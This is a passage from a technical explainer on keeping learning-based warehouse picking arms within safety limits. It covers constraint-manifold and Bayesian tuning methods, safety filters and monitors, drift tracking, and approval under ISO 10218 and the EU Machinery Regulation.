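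Real controllers work in discrete steps, which causes small violations. Suppose a tool moves at 1 m/s along the inside of a circular boundary with a radius of 50 cm, and the software updates its direction 50 times per second. Between updates the tool travels 2 cm in a straight line, which takes it 0.4 mm outside the circle. At 1.5 m/s it travels 3 cm and ends up 0.9 mm outside. The error grows with the square of the speed. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an account by the method's developers, says that such violations can't be eliminated, but faster updates can make them as small as needed.

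### Air hockey as a test of fast motion

The main test of ATACOM is air hockey, in which an industrial arm has to hit a puck hard without driving its mallet into the table. In simulation, with a correct model of the arm's top speed, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the update rate of 50 per second and to the arm's failure to follow its commands exactly.

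They then gave the software a wrong top speed, between 50% and 150% of the true one. The higher the assumed speed, the faster the puck and the more goals the arm scored, so anyone who looked only at the score would have preferred a value that was too high. But values above the true speed generally led to more frequent violations, because the software relied on motions that the arm was too slow to carry out.

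The real arm scored on 12% of its shots when it used the policy from the simulator. After 3,000 practice shots over about 24 hours, it scored on 71%, and the largest violation of its limits in the evaluations was close to zero. This is strong evidence that a robot can learn a fast task with contact on real hardware without breaking its limits. It doesn't show that a robot can safely learn to go faster, because the average puck speed was 0.97 m/s both before and after practice. A conventional planner hit the puck at 1.23 m/s and scored on 30% of its shots.

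Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. In a flat simulated world, a robot had to get past ten obstacles that moved along fixed patterns at up to 1.5 times its own top speed. It succeeded in 87% of runs when it received their exact velocities, 58% when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. In some runs, no action could have avoided a collision. A person walking at 1.6 m/s towards an arm capped at 1.0 m/s has a similar speed advantage.

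Near a limit, the original method also slows motion away from the boundary as much as motion towards it. Magliano and colleagues changed it to slow only motion towards the boundary. In simulation, robots learned faster with this change and usually broke limits no more often, except early in training. But on the air-hockey arm, the improved policies moved faster and may have caused small violations, because the model leaves out torque and the arm's low-level controller.

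The same simulations show why a limit has to be explicit when speed is rewarded. In two tasks, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that was not given the limits was still breaking them at the end of training, and performed better because of it. In another task, the policy it learned was safe even without them.

### A safety layer on a pretrained model

ATACOM can also be added to an already trained policy. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) did this with π0, a general-purpose vision-language-action model that they had fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations of putting objects into a box. The model issued 15 commands per second, and the safety layer adjusted them 60 times per second. The researchers covered the arm with imaginary spheres and drew a box around each obstacle in the camera images. The layer then kept every sphere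 outside the obstacle boxes, above the table and inside the workspace.

The real arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles without the layer, even though the demonstrations had been safe. It stayed within all the set limits with the layer. The success rate rose on the easiest task, because the gripper no longer crashed into the table before grasping, but fell somewhat on the other two.

The average time of a successful run rose only from 23 to 25 seconds, but the increase varied widely between tasks. Picking up a ball 10 cm from a large box took 30 seconds instead of 23, while the task with the most obstacles took 22 seconds either way. A layer of this kind therefore adds the most time where the item lies close to something the arm must not touch, as most items in a warehouse bin do.

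Contact is also a problem in picking. A suction cup has to press against the chosen package while the arm avoids the packages around it, so the software has to exempt one item from the limit on each pick. If it draws the box around the wrong package, or draws one box around two packages, it exempts a package the arm should avoid. Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes by hand to make them reliable and used several depth cameras. Neither approach would work unchanged at several hundred picks an hour.

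### Testing only settings predicted to be safe

An engineer who wants to tune only a few settings, such as one speed multiplier and one acceleration cap, may be able to use Bayesian optimisation instead of a neural network. This method tests a handful of settings on the real robot and fits a statistical model to the results. The model predicts how each untested setting would perform and how uncertain that prediction is. The method uses these predictions to choose the next test, but in its standard form it may choose a setting that breaks something.

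SafeOpt, introduced in 2015, restricts which settings a learning system may test. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to safety limits that are separate from performance. A picking arm needs separate limits because a fast pick can also be dangerous. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe, and SafeOpt tests a new setting only if even a pessimistic prediction stays within every limit. Among the permitted settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might reveal more safe settings, then tests the one with the most uncertain prediction.

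The rule is easiest to follow in one dimension. Take the half-kilogram item and 15-newton cup from earlier, with a load of 9.8 newtons at the taught speed. An engineer wants to raise the speed multiplier in steps of 0.01 while keeping the peak load below 13 newtons. Suppose the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.3 newtons, and the load never rises by more than 15 newtons per unit of the multiplier, or 0.15 newtons per step. A new setting is then safe if

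measured load + 0.3 + 15 × (new setting − tested setting) ≤ 13

If the tuner always tries the highest permitted setting, and the sensor happens to read correctly, it proceeds as follows.

| Setting tested | Measured load | Highest possible load | Highest setting now permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.80 N | 10.10 N | 1.19 |
| 1.19 | 11.84 N | 12.14 N | 1.24 |
| 1.24 | 12.43 N | 12.73 N | 1.25 |
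| 1.25 | 12.56 N | 12.86 N | 1.25 |

The learning method stops at 1.25 times the original speed after four tests, which shortens the motion by 20%. The true limit is about 1.28, so stopping at 1.25 gives up little speed. The steps get smaller as the load approaches the limit, whereas an engineer who raised the speed by 0.19 each time would take the load from 11.8 to 14.2 newtons on the second increase, past the limit.

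The result depends on both assumptions. If the engineer believed that the load rises by at most 5 newtons per unit, the first test would seem to permit a setting of 1.58, but the load there is 17 newtons, so the item would fall on the second test. If the sensor always read 2 newtons too low, the tuner would move up in small steps and stop at 1.41, with a real load of 14.6 newtons and almost no margin left.

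### The smoothness assumption in practice

SafeOpt usually replaces the fixed slope with a Gaussian process, a model in which similar settings have similar results and the uncertainty σ grows with distance from the tested ones. As *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) writes the rule, a setting is safe if the upper confidence bound for each constrained quantity is below its limit. In the example, this would mean

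predicted load + β·σ ≤ 13

The factor β determines how pessimistic the bound is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the version that most analyses of SafeOpt use:

β = *B* + *R*·√(2·(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

*B* is an upper limit on how sharply the unknown function can vary, in a specific mathematical sense. *R* describes the size of the measurement noise, which must average to zero and rarely be extreme. γ measures how much the tests so far could have revealed. δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail at some point in the whole series of tests. With δ = 1%, an operator who tuned 500 cells independently should be prepared for the bounds to fail in about five of them.

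In practice, nobody knows *B*. Fiedler and colleagues found that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb for β instead, which voids the safety guarantee that is the method's main selling point. They propose a version called LoSBO that needs only a maximum slope for its safety, much like the example above. A maximum slope is easier for an engineer to discuss than *B*, which has no everyday meaning. It can be expressed in newtons per unit of speed, and physics provides a rough figure, since acceleration grows with the square of the multiplier. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates an upper limit for *B* from the data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

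Experiments on real robots began with a small drone in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Berkenkamp and colleagues later tuned a drone's controller for different flying speeds, using results from one speed to choose safe settings at another. A picking cell could do the same with item weight, using tests with a 200-gram item to help choose a cautious first setting for a 300-gram one.

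*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) reports a test of a new algorithm, CoLSafe, on a Franka robot arm. The algorithm tuned three stiffness settings to make the arm follow a path accurately without hitting an obstacle. Tuning started from the manufacturer's values, and each setting could range from zero to 1.2 times its original value. CoLSafe improved the arm's performance faster than SafeOpt did. Starting from the manufacturer's settings would also be sensible in a warehouse, though the experiment tuned stiffness and not speed.

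SafeOpt can also miss good settings. If an arm vibrates badly at multipliers between 1.10 and 1.15 but runs smoothly at 1.20, SafeOpt stops below 1.10 because it can't cross the unsafe gap. *GoSafe* (2021) describes an extension that also considers the robot's state during a trial, which lets it find safe settings beyond the gap. For a speed limit, stopping at the gap may be better, since the arm has to pass through the bad speeds whenever it speeds up or slows down.

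The method works best with few settings. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) warns that such algorithms may struggle to enlarge the safe region with more than ten parameters, so they could tune a speed policy's multipliers but not the network itself. They also need a measurement of how close each trial came to failure, such as the lowest vacuum pressure in each pick. And they assume the relationship between settings and results stays the same, so a setting found with new suction cups needs retesting once the cups have worn.

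### Limits that nobody wrote down

Suppose a supplier changes the cap on a detergent bottle, and the new one leaks when the arm accelerates the bottle sideways at more than 4 m/s². The weight, grip and joint readings stay the same. Constrained reinforcement learning has no cost term for leaks, Kiemel and Kröger's methods and ATACOM have no limit for them, and SafeOpt has no measurement of them. All four would let the arm spill detergent while it stayed within every limit set for it. A cautious fixed speed might have kept the acceleration below 4 m/s² by chance.

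Tölle and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that nobody can specify every limit in advance for a robot that handles unfamiliar objects. They suggest that a large language model could draft a list of limits for each task. The list might well cover the leaking bottle, since "keep liquids level" is an obvious entry. But someone would still have to shake the bottle to find out that its acceleration limit is 4 m/s² and not 6.

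An operator can at least find gaps in the list after an incident by asking, for every drop, spill, damaged item and near miss, which written limit should have prevented it. If no limit covers the incident, the list needs a new entry. If one does and the arm followed it, either the limit is set to the wrong value or the sensor is wrong.

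## Filters and monitors that sit outside the learner

Retraining a policy can weaken the limits built into it without the engineer noticing. In a more robust design, the learner proposes motions and a separate, simpler component can change or reject them.

Control engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for systems that had to take on new software while they were running. It has three parts:

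- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify,
- a simple controller that engineers have verified,
- a decision module that hands control to the simple controller while it can still bring the system to safety.

In a picking cell, the learned policy is the complex controller, and the simple controller usually just brakes. The learned policy can change every day because the safety argument depends only on the simple controller and the monitor that switches to it.

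The right moment for the handover depends on the arm's speed. Suppose an arm moving towards a shelf needs 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². It stops within 35 cm from 1.0 m/s, but needs 67.5 cm from 1.5 m/s. A decision module that always hands over 40 cm from the shelf would be too late at the higher speed, so the module has to use the arm's current speed. It also needs its own measurements, because if it uses the learned network's estimate of the distance to the shelf, a single error makes both fail.

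### Safety functions in the robot's controller

The outermost safety layer comes with the arm. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* lists ten limits an engineer can set: joint position, joint speed, planes in space that the arm may not cross, tool orientation, tool and elbow speed, force in a clamping situation, momentum, mechanical power, stopping time, and stopping distance.

The controller slows the arm so that it can always stop within the limits on stopping time and distance. With the reaction time and braking above, a 30 cm limit would hold the arm to about 0.91 m/s, whatever speed the learner requested. If a heavy item reduced the deceleration to 2.0 m/s², and the controller's braking model included this, the maximum speed would fall to about 0.84 m/s. The position limits also allow for the expected stopping distance, so the arm slows before reaching a forbidden plane.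 These calculations all assume that the brakes work as expected, so worn brakes can still make them wrong.

A cell usually needs several of these functions together. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, a robot that permits contact normally needs safe speed monitoring as well as safe force monitoring. Without speed monitoring, the arm may be moving too fast to stop in time once the controller detects a high force.

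A single data-sheet figure doesn't show how much reaction times vary. For an older generation of its arms, Universal Robots (2018) gave a realistic maximum of about 300 milliseconds for an emergency stop on the smallest model and 400 on the two larger ones. The worst case, 1,250 milliseconds, assumes that all joint monitoring fails at once with the arm at top speed and that the controller cuts the power after 524 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in 400 milliseconds and 2 m in 1,250.

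None of the ten functions measures the grip, so their readings can all be normal while a suction cup loses its seal, a carton tears or a bottle leaks. They also don't locate people, which requires a scanner or camera connected to the controller.

The speed limit applies at the elbow, the tool flange and points the engineer has defined on the tool, but a long box can extend beyond these. If the arm swings about its base with the outermost monitored point 80 cm from the axis, the end of a box that sticks out another 30 cm moves 1.375 times as fast as that point. With a limit of 1.0 m/s, the box can hit someone at nearly 1.4 m/s. The engineer should therefore define a point at the far end of the largest item the arm may carry.

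### Filters that correct a command

A protective stop wastes time and can throw the item, so it helps to correct a bad command before it triggers one. Many safety filters do this with a control barrier function (CBF), a function *h* of the system's state that is non-negative on the safe set. The filter permits only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ·*h*

Far from the limit, *h* is large and is allowed to fall quickly. Near the limit it is allowed to fall only slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. The constant γ sets how late the slowdown begins.

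In each control cycle, the filter takes the learner's command *u*ₗ and finds the permitted command *u* closest to it:

minimise (*u* − *u*ₗ)² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ·*h* and the arm's own limits

If *u*ₗ already meets the conditions, the solution is *u*ₗ itself and the filter changes nothing.

Suppose an arm is approaching a stationary person and must stay at least 25 cm away. Then *h* is the distance minus 0.25 m, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ γ·*h*. With γ = 2 per second, the arm may move at 1.0 m/s when it is 75 cm away and at 0.2 m/s when it is 35 cm away. With γ = 10, it may still move at 1.0 m/s at 35 cm. To keep meeting the condition from there, it would have to slow down at 10 m/s², four times what its brakes can deliver. It would need 20 cm to brake, so it would stop 10 cm closer to the person than allowed. A high γ lets the robot move faster, but it is safe only if *h* accounts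 for braking.

The position between the learner and the motors also suits other methods, such as the ATACOM layer that Tölle and colleagues put behind a general-purpose robot model. Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, used an optimiser as the filter, correcting a short stretch of motion at a time. They trained a simulated arm to carry an object across a table, then tested it with a block added. Without the filter, the arm collided in 32% to 100% of runs, depending on the block's position. With the filter, it never collided and came no closer than 1.67 cm; the required minimum was 1.5 cm. It reached its goal in every run for two of the three block positions, and in 83% of runs when the block was directly in its way.

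Those results are encouraging for an unexpected carton on a table, but the block never moved. People move, so a filter has to rely on some assumption about where they are going.

### Predicting the closest approach during braking

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma and colleagues define *h* as the smallest distance expected between the arm and the person while the arm brakes to a complete stop, minus a 25 cm allowance. This definition accounts for both the arm's braking and the person's motion.

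The software recalculates this 500 times a second. It assumes that the arm keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². It estimates the person's velocity and acceleration from camera images and assumes that the acceleration stays constant. The distance between the arm and the person can be smallest only at the start, at the end of the reaction time, when the arm stops, or when both have the same velocity along the line between them, so the software compares only those moments.

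A standard SSM module, which applies the distance formula given earlier, instead assumes the worst case, that the person approaches at a steady 1.6 m/s. This difference probably accounts for much of the new filter's speed gain. Suppose a person stands still 1.2 m from an arm that approaches at 1.0 m/s. The arm needs 35 cm to stop, so the predicted distance is a comfortable 85 cm. The standard formula would hold the arm to 0.75 m/s in case the person started walking. If they did start at the worst moment, at the full 1.6 m/s, they would cover 88 cm while the faster arm reacted and braked, and would touch it. Although nobody reaches walking speed instantly and the arm might back away as well as brake, the new filter still depends on its prediction of how the person will move.

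Parma and colleagues built two controllers around this filter. The dodging controller follows the planned motion as closely as the CBF condition allows, and may leave the path to avoid a person. The path-keeping controller can also slow its progress along the path, and limits how far each joint may stray from it. Both ran for 15,000 simulated seconds, a little over four hours, against recordings of a moving person. A third controller used the standard SSM module.

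| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSM module | 41 | 100% | 15% of nominal |
| Dodging | 994 | 62.9% | not applicable |
| Path-keeping | 789 | 92.9% | 81% of nominal |

The dodging controller ran the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints, and in a picking cell a missed waypoint could be a missed pick. Multiplying laps by the share of waypoints reached gives the equivalent of 625 complete laps for dodging and 733 for path-keeping, so the path-keeping controller is more productive.

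The standard module's result is harder to interpret. If an average pace of 81% produced 789 laps, a pace of 15% should have produced about 146, but the module completed only 41. A real person, unlike a recording, might also have stepped back to let the robot finish. The new filter is clearly faster in this test, but "19 times faster" would be a poor forecast for a working cell.

The path-keeping controller also followed its path more accurately. On a real UR10e arm, its average error was 1.1 cm, compared with 2.3 cm for the dodging controller. The published limit on how far the first two joints may stray looks wrong, because 4.43 radians is about 70% of a full turn and would hardly restrict the arm. The intended unit may be degrees.

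### Where the prediction failed

During a test on the real arm with live tracking, the robot was at times still moving towards a person who was already inside the minimum distance. Parma and colleagues explain that the person's motion had changed faster than the software estimated, and the arm could not reverse at once. The arm was already braking or starting to dodge at those times, and it often moved away soon afterwards. They suggest an allowance larger than 25 cm.

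They don't report a total for these intervals or compare it with the standard module's, so nobody can tell how much the extra laps reduced safety. Their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety holds only if people move as predicted, the tracking is accurate, and the arm can accelerate as hard as the filter requires.

The computer also has to solve the optimisation within each 2-millisecond cycle. It missed this deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour. After a miss, the controller repeats its previous command. An isolated miss hardly matters, because an arm at 1.0 m/s moves only 2 mm in one cycle. A run of misses would matter, particularly if difficult calculations tend to occur when a person moves suddenly. An engineer could make the arm brake after, say, five consecutive misses, or 10 milliseconds. The controller already brakes as hard as it can when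 the optimisation has no solution.

The researchers chose the settings with Optuna, an automatic optimiser, which favoured faster progress along the path and penalised tracking errors and safety violations. This search produced the filter's γ, which was 9.65 in the path-keeping controller. Because safety violations were only penalised, the search could trade them against speed, even though the filter was supposed to enforce safety as a hard constraint.

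This undermines the separation that the Simplex architecture depends on. If an optimiser can gain speed by making the filter more permissive, it will use up the filter's margin just as it would the arm's. An engineer can still tune comfort settings automatically, such as how smoothly the arm returns to its path. But the allowance, reaction time, deceleration and γ should come from measurement, and the optimiser should not be able to change them.

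### Checking a complete stop before every move

A reachability filter calculates every place a person could reach before the arm has stopped, and every place the arm could occupy in that time, without predicting what the person will do. It lets the arm move only if the two regions stay apart. At an assumed top speed of 2 m/s, a hand can travel 1.1 m if the arm takes 0.55 seconds to stop, but only 0.4 m if it takes 0.2 seconds. An arm that slows down can stop sooner, so it can keep working much closer to a person.

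Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, combined such a filter with a learned policy. The policy chose a new target for the joints five times a second, and the filter ran 250 times a second. Like Kiemel and Kröger's fallback, the filter keeps a stop ready that has already passed the check, and uses it whenever the next step fails. Unlike theirs, it allows for moving obstacles, checking each 4-millisecond step, and the stop along the same path that would follow, against every place the person could reach. If the tracking is accurate and nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, the arm is guaranteed to be stationary before anyone can touch it, though people can still walk into it once it has stopped.

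In simulation with random targets, the policy without the filter hit the person dangerously in about 20% of runs. With the filter there were no such collisions, and both versions reached about 65% of their targets. In a harder test, where the person stood in the direct path, the unfiltered policy never learned to get round them and still collided in about a quarter of runs late in training. The filtered policy learned a way round, probably because early collisions no longer cut its training runs short. All of these tests used one recording of a person, with small changes in position and timing, so they are weak evidence of how well the policy would handle other movements, though the filter's guarantee does not depend on the recording.

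The filter protects the person but doesn't prevent the arm from dropping the item. Thumm and Althoff limited each joint to an acceleration of 2 rad/s² and a jerk of 15 rad/s³ for planned motions, but allowed 10 rad/s² and 400 rad/s³ for the emergency stop. If a joint swings an item 80 cm from its axis, the item's deceleration can rise from 1.6 to 8 m/s² within a few hundredths of a second. The half-kilogram item from the earlier examples starts to slide at about 6 m/s². A picking arm would need a gentler stop, which takes longer and so enlarges the region a person could reach before the arm stops.

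### Filters for policies that output chunks

Policies that output action chunks commit the arm to a longer stretch of motion at once. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) checks the whole stretch before the arm carries it out, including the space the arm sweeps through between commands, and checks that a safe stop exists at the end. If either check fails, the arm follows its stored backup plan.

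The test of the filter used a simulated arm that had to pick a can out of clutter. Without the filter, a diffusion policy, which generates motions by refining random noise, succeeded in 78% of runs. It often pushed other objects aside, so only 58% of runs were both successful and safe. With the filter, 68% of runs were successful and all of those were safe, but the average run took nearly twice as many steps. The policy kept generating motions that the filter rejected.

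A filter can raise or lower the rate of safe successes. Across 32 policies of two types, the change ranged from an 18-point drop to a 16-point gain, in percentage points. Some policies had apparently succeeded mainly by breaking the rules, so ranking policies without the filter can favour the wrong one.

Jung and colleagues also ran the method on a real arm that carried a bottle past wine glasses. Each plan took 0.42 seconds to compute, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 67 cm in that time. The method assumes that obstacles don't move, so in a warehouse it would suit shelves and bins, but people would require a faster filter.

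### Allowing contact that is gentle enough

An arm that stops before every possible contact works slowly when people are right beside it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extends the stored-stop method so that the arm may touch a person if its energy is low enough. The permitted energy depends on the body part, the shape of the tool, and whether the arm could clamp the person against something. When the body part can move away, the impact speed that injures skin is 5 to 20 times higher than when it is clamped.

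Their software treats a contact as clamping unless it can rule that out. It can do so if no table or wall is within the person's reach, if the gap between arm and surface is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface.

To compare methods, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have got through its planned motion with each method, as a share of how far it would have got with no safety system.

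| Method | Share of motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that prevents any contact | 59.2% |
| Limit contact energy, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit contact energy by type of contact | 92.6% |

On the real arm, the last method completed 93.7% and the last-moment stop completed 55.9%. In clamping tests with a force-measuring device, every reading stayed within its limit. The tests covered five body parts and four tool shapes, with five readings for each combination. These readings are stronger evidence than a simulated count of collisions because the device measured the contact directly.

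Productivity was 92.6% with a blunt tool and 92.5% with sharp ones, so an operator could treat every parcel as sharp-cornered and lose almost no time, at least where clamping is rarely possible. The robot would lose more time in a bin with walls around the gripper.

The method also assumes that people don't actively move into a painful contact, so the calculation includes only the robot's speed. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s into an arm that approaches them at 0.5 m/s, they meet at 2.1 m/s, and the contact energy is about 18 times what the robot's speed alone would give. Thumm and colleagues point out that most contact-limiting methods make a similar assumption. The assumption is reasonable for someone watching the arm, but less so in a busy aisle where people carry boxes that block their view. The experiments also relied on a motion-tracking system, which few warehouses have.

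### When the learner comes to depend on the filter

A filter that works well can make the policy behind it worse. Suppose the reward counts only time, and the filter slows the arm smoothly before every obstacle. A policy that always requests top speed then scores at least as well as one that slows down by itself, so training does not reward slowing down. The arm ends up operating at the filter's boundary, where any error in the filter becomes a violation.

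Frequent interventions also give the filter more chances to fail. Suppose it fails once in a million interventions, and the arm makes 600 picks an hour. The expected time to a failure is about nine and a half years of continuous work if the filter intervenes in 2% of picks, but under five months if it intervenes in half of them.

One remedy is to subtract points for each intervention, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated mobile robot. A penalty of 0.01 made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else and performed its task much worse.

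They had more success checking each proposed action before the robot started it. If the action might later force an emergency stop, software replaced it with a random action that passed the check, or with the nearest suitable target. In a simulated task beside a person, emergency stops fell from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%, with little or no loss in performance. The arm moved more smoothly as a result, which would help a suction cup keep hold of its item.

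Fewer emergency stops may mean only that the filter is correcting the policy earlier, not that the policy has become safer, so an operator should count replaced actions as well as stops. Training with the filter in place and basing the reward on the commanded motion, as Kiemel and Kröger did, teaches the policy to rely on the filter less.

Engineers can also measure directly how much a policy depends on the filter by running each new version in simulation with the filter switched off. If a new version picks 5% faster but breaks twice as many limits in these runs, the filter is now preventing violations that the policy used to avoid on its own. Engineers should reject that version even if the cell breaks no limits with the filter on.

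Imitation-trained policies have a different problem because they don't learn from the filter. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *LAGO Policy* that short-range corrections can push a robot into situations that are rare in its demonstrations, where the policy makes worse proposals and needs still more correction. Their method also predicts where the gripper is meant to end up. If something blocks the direct route, a conventional planner steers the arm round it and back to situations like those in the demonstrations. Better training also helps. In one of the maze tests for *RAIL*, a policy late in training needed far fewer interventions than an early version, although its training included no information about the filter's limits.

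### Watching for slow change

The filters above check one motion at a time, so a margin can shrink for weeks without any motion failing a check. A separate monitor can track the margins over time and return the arm to an earlier speed when they shrink too far. None of the filter studies above tested such a monitor over months of work, so the thresholds in this table are only illustrations.

| Signal | What to record | Return to the earlier speed if |
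|---|---|---|
| Closest approach | Smallest predicted distance each time a person comes near | The closest 5% of encounters are 5 cm closer than at approval |
| Filter interventions | Corrections, replaced actions and stops per 1,000 picks | The rate doubles |
| Vacuum | Lowest pressure difference in each pick, by type of item | The average over 100 picks falls by 0.5 kPa |
| Braking distance | A test stop each shift with the same load, pose and speed | It grows from 20 to 22 cm |

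Vacuum shows why a trend is more useful than a count of failures. The cup in the earlier examples bears 15 newtons at 30 kPa. With a load of 14 newtons, it drops the item once the pressure difference falls below 28 kPa. Suppose the readings are normally distributed from pick to pick, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kPa. The cup then drops about 1 item in 30,000 at an average of 30 kPa, and about 1 in 740 at 29.5 kPa.

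The risk of a drop has then grown about fortyfold, but 100 picks would still most likely pass without one. But the average over those picks is accurate to about 0.05 kPa, so a fall of 0.5 kPa is unmistakable. At 600 picks an hour, the monitor would detect the change within ten minutes.

Interventions also give an earlier warning than accidents because they are much more common. If the filter normally intervenes 20 times per 1,000 picks, that number typically varies by about 4 or 5 either way by chance, so a rise to 40 is noticeable in less than two hours. The cause may be harmless, such as extra staff before Christmas, but the arm can run at its earlier speed while someone investigates.

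Braking distance needs to be measured in a standard test. Fraunhofer's *User Manual SSMPlugin* (2022), for software that displays separation distances in a simulated cell, warns that braking time and distance depend heavily on the robot's speed, payload and pose. A week with more heavy parcels could therefore look like brake wear. When brakes do wear, the protective field has to grow by more than the increase in braking distance. With the values used earlier, if braking from 1.0 m/s takes 22 cm instead of 20, the field has to be 8 cm larger, because a person can also walk further while the robot stops.

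The monitor should compare new readings with those recorded when the speed was approved. If it compares each week's readings with the previous week's, a margin that shrinks by 1% a week never triggers an alarm, although 26% of it is gone after 30 weeks.

A rule for going back to the earlier speed could work like this:

1. Engineers record all four signals at the approved speed and fix the thresholds before the learner changes anything.
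2. If a signal crosses its threshold, the controller finishes the current pick and loads the last approved setting. If the signal concerns people or brakes, it slows the arm immediately, but gently enough to keep hold of the item.
3. The learner stays switched off until someone has found the cause. Otherwise it may simply work its way back to the same speed.

The earlier speed may no longer be safe, because it was approved for the hardware's condition at the time. If braking from 1.0 m/s now takes 22 cm, the original 1.48 m field permits only about 0.93 m/s. Going back from 1.2 to 1.0 m/s would still leave the arm moving too fast until a technician repairs the brakes or an engineer lowers the cap.

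## Who may change an approved speed

A speed is approved together with a measured stopping distance, a scanner field size, a particular gripper and a maximum item weight. Anyone who raises the speed has to check which of these still fit the new speed.

### How engineers approve a cell

ISO 10218 divides the work between two companies. Part 1 of the standard covers the manufacturer of the arm. Part 2 covers the integrator, the company that gives the arm a gripper and a job and builds the cell around it. The integrator's work runs roughly as follows:

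1. **Risk assessment.** The integrator lists the cell's uses and foreseeable misuses, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. Designing a hazard out takes priority over guards and sensors, and warnings come last.
2. **Stopping performance.** The arm's manufacturer supplies stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. Under the 2025 edition, an arm whose controller limits its own stopping time and distance no longer needs these figures. A careful integrator still measures the stop in the finished cell.
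3. **Safety settings.** The integrator enters the speed cap, position limits and scanner fields. Software then computes a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a setting.
4. **Validation.** Tests show that each safety function works as the risk assessment assumes. If people may touch the moving arm, the integrator also measures contact force and pressure.
5. **Handover.** The user receives the reliability, response time and settings of every safety function.

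A later change reopens part of this work, though rarely all of it.

| Change | What engineers need to check again |
|---|---|
| Higher speed | Stopping distance, field size, contact force, grip during a sudden stop |
| Heavier item | Stopping distance, joint torque, grip, contact force |
| New gripper | Contact pressure, speed-monitored points on the tool, weight and balance, grip |
| New kind of goods | Grip, contact pressure, harm if an item breaks |

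### What ISO 10218 added in 2025

The chapter-by-chapter comparison by Hartmann and colleagues shows how much more an integrator now has to prove.

| Topic | 2011 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workspaces | Four methods, with little detail | Detailed requirements, mostly from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066 |
| Distance formula for SSM | None | Binding annex |
| Limits on contact | None | Force and pressure values for 29 body regions, in an advisory annex |
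| Measuring contact | None | Mandatory for contact applications, with an advisory method |
| Reliability of safety functions | One general level, adjustable through the risk assessment | Minimum levels for specific functions |
| Safety settings | General requirements | Checksums and protection against unauthorised changes |
| Tasks to consider in the risk assessment | 10 | 22, including changes to the application |
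| Cybersecurity | None | Threat assessment |

The reliability required of a robot's safety functions depends on its class. Class I robots have a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 0.25 m/s. An arm that moves at 1.5 m/s is in Class II, whose safety functions must reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

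Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurements and paperwork to lengthen commissioning and raise engineering costs. They suggest that validated simulations could eventually replace some of the physical tests. Until then, an operator who often changes the speed of a shared station will pay for much of this work each time.

### Motion that changes after approval

The 2025 edition covers controller safety functions like those described earlier. These functions work the same way whether the trajectory came from an engineer or a neural network, so an integrator can approve a set of limits without testing every motion within them.

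However, Hartmann and colleagues list no rule for how much a program may change itself before someone has to validate the cell again. Under the standard, the task program is part of the application, and the risk assessment has to consider software integration and changes to the application. The integrator therefore has to decide in advance which changes the approval covers.

If the learner picks a different speed below the cap, the safety settings and their checksum stay the same. But if someone raises the cap from 1.5 to 1.8 m/s, the checksum changes, and the old validation no longer matches the cell. A matching checksum doesn't prove that the cell is still safe, because worn brakes or a new kind of parcel can make it unsafe without changing the checksum.

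### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law makes some of these boundaries binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. Amendments in July 2026 did not change that date.

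The regulation has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct them at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards foreseeable from the way the behaviour is meant to evolve.

An arm could stay inside its movement space and still move too fast. Another rule, for all machines, covers that case. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

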